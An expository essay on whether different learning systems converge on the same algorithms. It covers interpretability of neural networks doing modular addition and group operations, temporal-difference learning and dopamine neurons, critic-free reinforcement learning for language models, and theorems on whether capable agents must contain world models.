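Modular addition forms what mathematicians call a group, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and each can be undone. The 120 ways of reordering five items form another group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the clock to all finite groups. One can write the operations of any such group as matrices, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. In the generalised algorithm, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To score a possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is largest when c is correct, because undoing c then cancels the combined operation exactly. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations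 and the total is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the algorithm reduces to the clock.

A group usually has several basic sets of matrices that a network could use, just as modular addition has several frequencies. The group of reorderings of five items has six such sets, ranging from single numbers to 6 × 6 matrices. The single numbers show only whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, which is easy to learn but not enough to solve the task. The 4 × 4 matrix is different for each of the 120 reorderings.

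Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used this algorithm. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-item group, both the sets learned and the number of sets varied with the seed. Most often a network learned the single numbers and the standard 4 × 4 set. Three other sets appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 set never appeared. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that networks learn solutions from the same family, but which ones a given network learns is partly arbitrary.

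The choice wasn't completely random, but better sets weren't always more common. Networks learned the standard 4 × 4 set more often than another 4 × 4 set that performs better for the same total size of weights. So a solution that appears in most runs may not be the best one available.

### Two readings of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on reorderings of five and six items and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every unit's input took only a few values. Each value corresponded to a block of reorderings called a coset, such as all those that move the first item to the third place.

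Suppose a unit helps determine whether two successive reorderings move the item in place 5 to place 1. The first reordering moves the item to some middle place, and the second must then move it from there to place 1. In Stander and colleagues' example, the second reordering adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit's input, depending on which place's item it moves to place 1. The first adds the negative of the number for the place where it puts the item. If the two places match, the contributions cancel. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final places, and together the answers identify the combined reordering without any matrix multiplication.

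The two readings are more similar than they sound. A reordering of five places can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix that shows which place goes to which, and this matrix splits into the standard 4 × 4 matrix and a constant. A network made of place-tracking units will therefore appear to contain the standard matrices, even if it never multiplies them. Finding those matrices in the embeddings and outputs, as Chughtai and colleagues did, doesn't show which reading is right. That depends on how the units combine their two inputs.

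Both teams tested their accounts by intervening in the networks, and both found supporting evidence. Stander and colleagues take this as a warning that it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". It also makes any claim of convergence harder to support, because two networks may seem to use the same algorithm under one account and different algorithms under the other.

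### One algorithm, or a looser description?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock, pizza and coset circuits are all versions of one abstract algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 7 and by 13 identify any whole number from 0 to 90, because 7 × 13 = 91 and the two share no factor greater than 1. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only one number is in both sets.

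The theorem doesn't help with a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, which has no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version, in which each block contains numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. With a modulus of 7, the neighbours of 2 are 1 and 3 at frequency 1, and 5 and 6 at frequency 2. If some units narrow the answer to 1, 2 or 3, and others narrow it to 2, 5 or 6, the answer must be 2.

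This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. According to a theorem in the paper, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113 to give every wrong answer at least a 50% chance of scoring at least 10% below the right one. Eight are enough for a modulus a hundred times larger. In several kinds of trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. In networks with one to four layers, the researchers also replaced the first-layer units with simple wave formulas, and the networks mostly stayed perfectly accurate. They needed more complicated formulas for the later layers of transformers.

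The abstract algorithm is a coarser description than the clock or the pizza. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a general recipe for searching a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features. They arrived at it by loosening an earlier hypothesis that networks would learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus had factors. Instead, the networks often learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't.

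This coarser description is still a discovery because it rules something out. It would be wrong if the units didn't follow waves, or if the number of frequencies grew in proportion to the modulus. The number does grow that way in networks with one layer of units and no trained embedding, which learn every possible frequency (29 for a modulus of 59), but the logarithmic prediction does not cover these networks. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a trained embedding or another layer sharply reduces the number, but they don't know why.

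The coarser description also leaves out details that can matter in practice. Unlike the abstract algorithm, the pizza formula identifies the pairs for which a network's confidence will be lowest. The extension to other groups is so far a conjecture. It relies on Stander and colleagues' results for reorderings, and McCracken and colleagues didn't test the many groups between simple addition and full reordering.

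A follow-up by some of the same researchers makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock and the pizza are not different algorithms at all. Instead of looking at units one by one, they collected all the units with the same frequency and examined the shape that their joint activity forms over all pairs of numbers. In their model, each first-layer unit receives the input

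cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + χ)

where φ and χ are shifts that differ from unit to unit. Because a + b = b + a, one might expect the two shifts to be equal. If they are, the joint activity depends only on the sum of the two points on the circle and fills a flat disc, as in the pizza. If the two shifts are independent, it keeps both angles separately and forms a torus, the shape of a doughnut's surface.

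The researchers then downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained. In both, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation among units of the same frequency, and the shape was a disc. The clock network's units also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

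The test on the original networks is good evidence that the pizza and clock networks have more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought. However, it compares the inputs to the first layer of units, and agreement there doesn't by itself explain why the outputs differed. Zhong and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means that the right answer's score depends strongly on the difference between the two numbers being added. The pizza network's value was 0.17 and the clock network's was 0.85.

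The new analysis also found that a network that joined the two embeddings end to end, instead of adding them, produced the torus. The architecture therefore still determines which of the two representations a network learns, but the two groups of architectures differ from those Zhong and colleagues proposed. Most of these networks use waves at a few frequencies, and the answer is where those waves line up.

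### Addition in language models

Language models learn ordinary addition, in which numbers don't wrap around, from text along with everything else. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in 2025 that three mid-sized language models represent a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines several circles with a line that rises with the number's size. A circle with a period of ten, for example, can represent the last digit, while the line represents roughly how large the number is. Interventions on the helix affected the models' answers, so the models use it. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that the models add with the clock algorithm, by combining the helices of the two inputs into the helix of the sum.

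Nikankin and colleagues had described arithmetic in language models quite differently in 2024. They traced it to a small set of units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raise the scores of the answers that fit. No single unit works out the sum, but many of them raise the right answer's score at once. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models use neither a general algorithm nor memorised answers.

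The two accounts may partly describe the same units. A unit that responds when the sum ends in 4 is one of many heuristics in the second account, but it could also be reading a circular representation with a period of ten, as in the first. The accounts' predictions would differ more clearly for unfamiliar numbers, where a true clock should keep working and a collection of separate patterns should fail on some numbers but not others.

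If many language models turn out to add with circles, they may use the same circles because of base ten rather than addition itself. Most numbers in text are written in base ten, which favors periods related to ten in every model trained on it. In Nanda and colleagues' networks, which received numbers as symbols without digits, the frequencies changed from run to run.

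## Learning from reward in dopamine neurons and in software

A rat that reaches a dead end in a maze may have taken the wrong turn many steps earlier, and it has to work out which of its choices led there. A program that loses a chess game after sixty moves has the same problem, which researchers call temporal credit assignment.

A learner could wait until the end of a task and then adjust every choice it made, but it would have to remember them all. In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced psychologists and biologists to another method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which the learner predicts its future reward and corrects the prediction at every step.

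### An error that moves back in time

A TD learner estimates the value V of each situation, which is the total reward it expects from then on. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the estimates are right, the value of the current situation equals the reward on this step plus the discounted value of the next situation. The difference between the two is the TD error:

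δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(current). It doesn't have to wait for the remaining rewards to arrive, because V(next) estimates them.

Suppose a light comes on, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. The discount factor is 0.9, all values start at zero, and the learner corrects each error completely. The light comes on without warning, so the value of the time before it stays at zero.

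| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the pause begins | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Trial 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Trial 3 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial 4, without juice | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

On the first trial, the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the value of the pause to 1. On the second, the step from light to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, which becomes the light's value, and the juice no longer produces an error. On the third, the light produces an error of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A learner that corrects only a tenth of each error needs many more trials, and the error moves back gradually from the juice to the light.

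The same error can also guide behaviour if the learner repeats actions that produce positive errors and avoids those that produce negative ones. In software, engineers call the part that chooses actions the policy and the part that estimates values the critic.

### The match with dopamine neurons

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the TD error with recordings from dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of monkeys. Dopamine is a chemical messenger involved in learning and motivation. The monkeys had to touch a lever when a light came on to get a drop of fruit juice.

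Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate exactly when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. The last two rows of the table show this pattern. In a further experiment, the neurons again fired a burst after the juice if it came half a second early or late.

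This became the standard example of an algorithm that engineers and evolution had found separately. David Badre, a neuroscientist quoted by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, says the 1997 paper and one from the year before showed "a striking correspondence" between reward learning in animals and the error signals in artificial systems. Engineers already used TD methods for practical prediction problems and had not designed them to imitate dopamine neurons.

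However, the two discoveries were not entirely independent. Schultz and colleagues point out that data on animal learning had inspired the TD algorithm. One such finding is blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the food does not surprise it. Psychologists had built models around such prediction errors by 1972, and Sutton and Barto extended the idea to sequences in time. It is therefore no great coincidence that TD learners and animals behave alike. The match with recordings from single neurons is better evidence of convergence, because the algorithm's inventors had no such recordings to copy.

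### Many predictions instead of one

The next comparison started from software. Ordinary TD learning predicts only the average reward, but in 2017 researchers at DeepMind showed that programs could do better by learning the whole distribution of possible rewards. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, say this can at least double the performance of deep learning systems, partly because the networks learn better representations.

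With a small change to the algorithm, the learner makes many predictions instead of one, and the relative weight of positive and negative errors varies from one prediction to another. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. With equal weights, a prediction settles at 5, the average. If positive errors count three times as much as negative ones, it settles at 7.5, because 3 × (10 − 7.5) = 1 × 7.5. With the opposite weights, it settles at 2.5. If the reward were always 5, all three predictions would settle at 5, so the spread of the predictions reflects the spread of the rewards.

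If dopamine neurons work this way, the same reward should be better than expected for some and worse for others. Dabney and colleagues looked for this in earlier recordings from mice. In one task, six mice received drops of water whose size varied at random among seven values, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Under the ordinary theory, every neuron should switch from a negative to a positive response at about the same drop size. Instead, some made the switch at a size between the two smallest, and others at a size between the two largest. A drop of 5 microlitres significantly raised the firing of 13 of the 40 neurons and lowered that of 10.

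Random variation between neurons could also produce such a spread, so the researchers split the data in half. The switching points in one half predicted those in the other, with a correlation of 0.58. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors tended to switch at larger drops, as the theory requires. The researchers could reconstruct the rough shape of the reward distribution, including its separate peaks, from the switching points and slopes.

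In a second task, five other mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% probability of water. Of 31 neurons, 10 responded to the 50% odour more optimistically than average and 9 more pessimistically. Chance would produce about 3 such neurons in total.

Most of the neurons came from different recording sessions, so a mouse's changing expectations might explain some of the variety among them. But Dabney and colleagues found no relation between a neuron's optimism and how eagerly the mouse licked for water, and they found both optimistic and pessimistic neurons in the animal with the most recordings. The result is stronger evidence than the original match in one respect, because the theory came from engineering and led researchers to a pattern that neuroscientists had mostly dismissed as measurement error.

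Later studies found similar codes elsewhere in the brain. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports diverse value predictions in single neurons of the primate cingulate cortex. The study also tested the learning process, and found that the neurons differed in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) recorded from the striatum, where dopamine is thought to update stored values. Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4* (2025), a summary of a talk by Lowet, says the work provides causal evidence that the brain represents a full distribution of value, possibly through an opponent circuit. In an earlier workshop paper, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Mammalian Brain*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2023) described "a remarkable degree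 of convergence" between the brain and the software.

### Several discount factors

A value computed with a single discount factor does not separate the size of a reward from its delay. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 in two steps and a reward of 2 in three steps both have a value of 0.25. With γ = 0.9, their values are 0.81 and 1.46, so a learner that uses both discount factors can distinguish them.

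In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) modelled an agent made of many small learners, each with its own discount factor. Each learner discounted delayed rewards exponentially, but together they discounted them hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently. In 2025, Paul Masset and colleagues reported that dopamine neurons in mice discount rewards at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task correlated with its rate in another.

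*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, a 2025 preprint by Naoshige Uchida, who co-authored several of the distributional studies, and his team, traces the computation of the error to a loop between dopamine neurons and one type of cell in the striatum. When the researchers stimulated those striatal cells for a long time, dopamine neuron activity settled below its baseline, and stronger stimulation lowered it further. The TD equation predicts this because, when the value stays constant and no reward comes, the error is γV − V, which is negative whenever γ is less than 1 and grows in size with V. According to The Transmitter's *Reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, Kauê Costa, a neuroscientist who was not part of the team, takes this to mean that reward learning doesn't necessarily require higher-order computation.

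### Learning backwards from the reward

The main rival account reverses the direction of learning. *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) proposes that when something important happens, such as the arrival of food, an animal looks back in memory for what came before it. Rewards are rarer than cues, so this may take less work than predicting after every cue.

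The ANCCR algorithm (pronounced "anchor") measures whether a cue precedes the reward more often than expected by chance. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how often the reward follows the cue. For example, if a light precedes 90% of rewards and there are twice as many lights as rewards, a reward follows 45% of the lights. In this account, dopamine signals that an event is important enough for the animal to learn its causes.

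ANCCR also reproduces the classic results, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests in which the two accounts' predictions differ. They measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens core, where support for the TD account had been strong.

In the first test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. The TD error should be largest at the beginning, when the sugar is least expected, and then fall slightly. Instead, the dopamine response increased with experience in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good.

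In another test, the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. The mice soon adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response to the cue didn't shrink the way discounting predicts. The researchers also didn't see the response move gradually back from the reward to the cue, as the error does in a slow TD learner, though another group had reported such a shift that same year.

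The last test suppressed dopamine between the second of two cues and the reward. The TD model predicted that the mice would fail to learn, but all of them learned, and the first cue still came to trigger dopamine release.

Jeong and colleagues concede that some version of TD learning might fit their data. A TD model must specify which situations the animal distinguishes, and theorists are free to choose them. Schultz and colleagues assumed that a separate signal marks each moment after a cue, but admitted that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals. If theorists can choose the situations after seeing the data, TD learning becomes almost impossible to refute, and the claim that it is the brain's algorithm has little content.

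### The defence of temporal differences

The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* calls the results intriguing but points to the large body of evidence for the TD error. Defenders of the TD account have since tried to work out what the animal believes about its situation. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes*, a 2025 commentary, describes a study by Qian, Burrell and colleagues in which dopamine followed the prediction errors of a TD learner that takes those beliefs into account.

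Their experiment gave mice extra rewards that didn't follow the cue they had learned. For some mice, the extra rewards came after a different cue, while for others they came without warning. On the TD account, rewards without warning make the waiting time more valuable, so the learned cue is less of an improvement and should lose more of its dopamine response. If mice learn only by looking back from each reward to what came before it, it shouldn't matter whether another cue came first. The response fell more when the extra rewards came without warning, as TD predicts.

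*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (January 2026) disputes this conclusion. Mice may treat two cues that precede the same reward as equivalent. If so, the announced rewards still followed what the mice treated as the same cue and weakened the old association less, which is compatible with backward learning.

*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, published in February 2026, reports that the amount mice learn from each experience is proportional to the time between rewards. If rewards come a tenth as often, mice learn about ten times as much from each one, so the total time they need to learn stays the same. This follows from the backward account. A TD model could include the same rule, but only as an extra assumption.

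Dopamine may also have other functions. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) measured subtle movements in mice and argue that the dopamine signal reflects how an animal acts rather than what it learns (*Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*). Technology Networks' *Dopamine Encodes Direction Errors To Steer Behavior* describes a separate dopamine signal that rises as a mouse moves toward a goal and falls as it moves away. By spring 2026, Geoffrey Schoenbaum thought the prediction-error theory was starting to look outdated, according to Infobae's *Dopamina bajo la lupa* (2026). Exame's *Novas descobertas desafiam 'teoria do prazer' no cérebro* (2026) reports David Redish's view that the new data complicate the model without fully invalidating it.

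The evidence for TD-like signals is too good to dismiss, especially since the circuit study, but it doesn't show that they drive all reward learning. In both accounts, an animal ends up predicting its rewards, but the algorithm that produces the predictions differs. The evidence for convergence is therefore stronger for what animals learn than for how they learn it.

### Training language models without a critic

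Engineers now train many language models on reward without a learned value estimate. A model writes its answer one token (a small piece of text) at a time and usually gets a reward only at the end, for example if a checker accepts its solution to a maths problem. Engineers have to choose how to credit each token for that reward, so this is another credit assignment problem.

The established method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a critic to estimate the value of an unfinished answer. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this critic is typically as large as the language model. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that the critic is also hard to train because usually only the last token receives a reward.

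Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets the score

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, while other terms in the objective keep the model from changing too much at once. If all eight answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from them.

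GRPO does little to assign credit within an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that every token gets the same score and that the method usually needs far more answers per question. If a proof goes wrong in its last line, training discourages the good lines too. With a critic, the estimated chance of success might fall from 60% to 5% at that line, so training could penalize that line specifically. GRPO reinforces useful steps only because, over many samples, they appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

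Even so, the method works well enough that DeepSeek used it in V3, and *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the same basic procedure. So there are good ways to learn from delayed reward without a learned value estimate or a TD error. Natural selection is another example, since it favours organisms that leave more offspring than others without predicting their success.

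GRPO keeps one part of value prediction. The group's mean reward estimates the model's expected reward on that question, so R minus the mean is still a reward prediction error. GRPO computes this estimate afresh each time instead of learning and storing it.

It can do so because a computer can attempt the same question many times. A mouse can't repeat the same experience eight times and compare the results, and it has to learn while it is acting, so stored predictions are much harder to do without, whether the brain learns them forwards or backwards. Language models may face similar limits as their tasks get longer. When one attempt takes hours, repeating it many times is expensive, and a single score at the end gives little information about any one step, so a critic may again be worth the memory it uses.

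## Whether every capable agent needs a model of its world

Engineers call TD learning and GRPO model-free because neither has to learn a world model, which predicts how the world responds to each action. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit model, because the world is its own best model. If he was right, a world model is only one of several good solutions. Other researchers have tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent must have a world model.

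### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the oldest of these proofs in 1970. Their paper's title is its conclusion, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator keeps some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states the theorem formally. A regulator R responds to a system S, and together they produce an outcome Z. The regulator is good if it minimizes the entropy of Z, which makes the outcome as predictable as possible. The simplest regulators that reach this minimum always respond the same way to the same state of the system. Conant and Ashby called this mapping from states to responses a model.

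In a greenhouse that is either too hot or too cold, with a window and two identical heaters, a regulator could keep the temperature steady by opening the window in the heat and tossing a coin to choose a heater in the cold. The theorem doesn't apply to this regulator because it is unnecessarily complex, since always using the same heater works just as well. The simpler regulator is a rule with two entries, one for hot and one for cold, and it doesn't predict anything. If the greenhouse were so well insulated that its temperature never changed, the simplest good regulator would do nothing in every state, and it would still count as a model.

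The proof of the good regulator theorem falls well short of the popular reading, that anything that controls a system well must understand it. Richens and Everitt (2024) remark in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that "some imagination is needed" to get that lesson from the theorem. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In that paper's repaired version, a regulator has a model if an observer can consistently interpret its states as beliefs about the system. Every good regulator then has a model, but the model may be trivial. According to *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025), the original theorem also relies on premises that are unlikely to hold in the real world.

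Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. A controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. For example, to cancel a 50-hertz hum completely, it must contain something that oscillates at 50 hertz. But few agents regulate anything perfectly, and most do more than keep one quantity steady.

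### Adapting to a changed environment

Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to keep making good decisions when its environment changes. They described the environment as a network of causes and effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, and its reward depends on both the decision and the environment. When the environment changes, the agent is told what changed but can't retrain. Its regret is how far its average reward falls below the best possible average.

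They proved that, for almost all such tasks, the best decisions under every possible local change determine the whole network of causes behind the payoff, including causes the agent can't observe. They proved this by finding the point at which the best decision switches.

One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where patients have already had some treatment. Suppose that treating a sick patient gains 3 points and treating a healthy one loses 1, so treatment is worthwhile if the chance of disease is above 25%. Suppose we then tell the doctor that a random share of the patients has been cured, and raise that share until the doctor stops treating. If this happens when the share reaches half, the chance of disease among the others must be 50%, because half of 50% is 25%. Repeating this for patients who have and haven't been exposed to a suspected cause shows how strongly that cause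 acts. The causal facts can therefore be worked out from the doctor's decisions about whether to treat.

The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a cause that makes an effect more variable without changing the average payoff. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, errors in the recovered network grow in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an agent with an approximately correct causal model can find low-regret decisions.

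These conditions are demanding. The agent must cope with local changes to every variable in the environment, and its decision can't affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers diagnosing a patient or labelling a picture, but not driving a car.

### Pursuing goals with many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removed the second restriction by studying agents that act on their environment and receive new goals in it. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it has at least two actions. The probability p that a given action in one state leads to another state stays the same over time. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of all these transition probabilities.

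A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. A maintenance robot might have to repair a machine step by step or else find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

This is the regret bound, and δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

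The proof gives a procedure for inferring transition probabilities from such an agent's choices. For example, suppose a robot has a 30% chance of opening a sticking door each time it pushes. The robot is given a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then open the door on at most k of ten pushes, or press a red button and then open it on more than k of ten pushes. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome.

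| k | Chance of opening the door at most k times | Chance of opening it more than k times | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | Red |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green |

The robot switches to green at k = 3. Richens and colleagues subtract a half from 3 and divide by the number of attempts, which gives an estimate of 2.5/10 = 0.25. This method needs only the robot's first action for each value of k, so nobody has to watch the robot push the door.

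More attempts give a better estimate, even if the robot is far from perfect. With δ = 0.5, it may press the wrong button whenever that button's outcome is at least half as likely as the other button's, so it may switch too early or too late.

| Attempts | Depth of the goal | Estimate from a perfect robot | Possible estimates if δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.295 | 0.275 to 0.315 |
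| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.2995 | 0.2935 to 0.3055 |

The general guarantee is that the error is no larger than

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the robot with 100 attempts and δ = 0.5, this comes to 0.065, and quadrupling the number of attempts halves it. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But it needn't know about rare events. If only 1% of pushes opened the door, then with ten attempts the robot would press green for every k, and the procedure would estimate the probability as zero.

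The proof requires competence only at a small set of either-or goals like these. But such goals amount to questions about probabilities, and robots rarely need to do things like open a door at most three times out of ten. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that is good only at useful tasks, though Richens and colleagues think other sets of tasks would probably also suffice for the proof.

One experiment tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents that had seen 10,000 steps of experience, the average error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 200. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound. However, the agents already had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a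 model from behaviour, but not that an agent trained without a model will develop one.

### What the proof leaves open

The theorem doesn't cover agents that have only one-step goals. Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to reach the target, not how likely it is to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove this by considering environments where every action has the same effect. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities, so we can't put any limits on the probabilities by observing a perfect one-step agent's choices. The either-or goals avoid this problem because they make the agent compare two outcomes of the same repeated action.

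The theorem doesn't specify how the agent stores what it knows, even for long goals. In principle, the robot could look up its first action for every goal in an enormous table. The entries for the door would be red, red, red, green and so on. Together they would contain the 30%, although no single entry stands for it. A transformer, a recurrent network or a planner with an explicit map could all satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also stress that they haven't shown that an agent uses its world model to plan.

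So the theorem doesn't refute Brooks's claim that an agent can do without explicit representations, but it undermines one practical reason for avoiding them, which is that world models are hard to learn. An agent that has to handle many long goals must learn the information in a world model even if its training is model-free.

### Proofs for agents that can't see everything

Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and many choose actions partly at random. Richens and colleagues left the case of partial observation as an open question. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves results for both cases. The results assume only that the agent has low regret on average over a set of tests, rather than on every goal. Nayebi calls them selection theorems because they show which internal structure good performance selects for.

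Each test is a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. Suppose an event has an 80% chance and the agent bets on it 90% of the time. It wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while always betting on the event would win with probability 0.80. Its regret is the relative loss, 7.5%. In general, if m is the distance between the event's probability and one half, and w is the chance that the agent makes the worse bet, then

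regret = w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

A wrong bet adds almost no regret when the outcomes are about equally likely, but a lot when one is clearly more likely. An agent with low average regret must therefore bet correctly in most of the clear cases.

The same reasoning shows when an agent needs memory. A robot reaches a junction that always looks the same. The left-hand door has an 80% chance of being open if the robot passed a red light earlier, and a 20% chance if it passed a green one. A robot that doesn't remember which light it passed has to bet the same way in both cases. Whatever mixture of bets it chooses, its regret averages 37.5% across the two cases. Any robot that does much better must have kept some information about the light.

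Simple bets don't reveal exact probabilities, since an agent bets on an event whether its chance is 60% or 90%. To recover the probability, Nayebi has the agent choose repeatedly between betting on the event and entering a lottery, with a different known chance of winning the lottery each time. With ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and no regret, the root-mean-square error of the estimates is at most 0.05.

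Other theorems assume that the tests have more structure. If conditions change in ways that reverse the best bet, the agent must keep track of which conditions hold. Nayebi compares this record to an emotion. An animal's fear, for example, might record that a predator is near and affect everything it does. If the tests fall into separate groups, the agent must keep the distinctions that matter within each group, which he calls informational modularity. Despite the name, this doesn't require separate modules, because a single undivided memory can keep all the distinctions.

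Nayebi also proved that, under certain conditions, two agents that face the same tests must have equivalent internal states. Each possible history is labeled with the right bet on each test: yes, no or too close to call. An agent is minimal if it never stores a difference between two histories with the same labels. If both agents are minimal, their regret approaches zero, and the tests can expose every difference in labels, then both agents must sort the histories into the same groups. A fixed table can then translate each state of one agent into a state of the other, even if one stores "red" where the other stores 17.

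This proof relies heavily on minimality. The image networks described earlier have many dimensions that other networks lack, so they are probably far from minimal. Without that condition, two agents share only the distinctions that the tests require and can differ in anything else they store. The translation table can also be arbitrary. Two states that are close together in one agent may be far apart in the other, so a linear map could fail to find the equivalence. Separate theorems by Yamins and Nayebi on network layers address the form of the translation.

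Nayebi says that what he proves necessary depends on the agent's tasks, since no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions that don't affect how well it meets its goals.

### The further step to consciousness

In a blog post with the same title as his paper, *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi suggests that capable AI systems may inevitably become conscious. The paper proves the first step of this argument, that capable agents must have world models, memory and emotion-like variables. It makes no claim about the second step, from these features to first-person experience, which Nayebi says "has not been proven".

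He offers several reasons for the second step. An agent has to model itself as well as the world to predict the results of its own actions. The convergence theorem implies that as robots become competent at human tasks, their internal states will match those of people. He also cites findings that language models have emotion-like variables and can introspect to some degree.

None of these reasons shows that an agent with a world model must represent itself as a subject. A table of transition probabilities predicts the results of the agent's actions without representing the agent as a subject, much as a chess program can work out what its moves will do. The post also omits the minimality condition from the convergence result, and neither people nor robots are known to be minimal or to have vanishing regret on the same tests.

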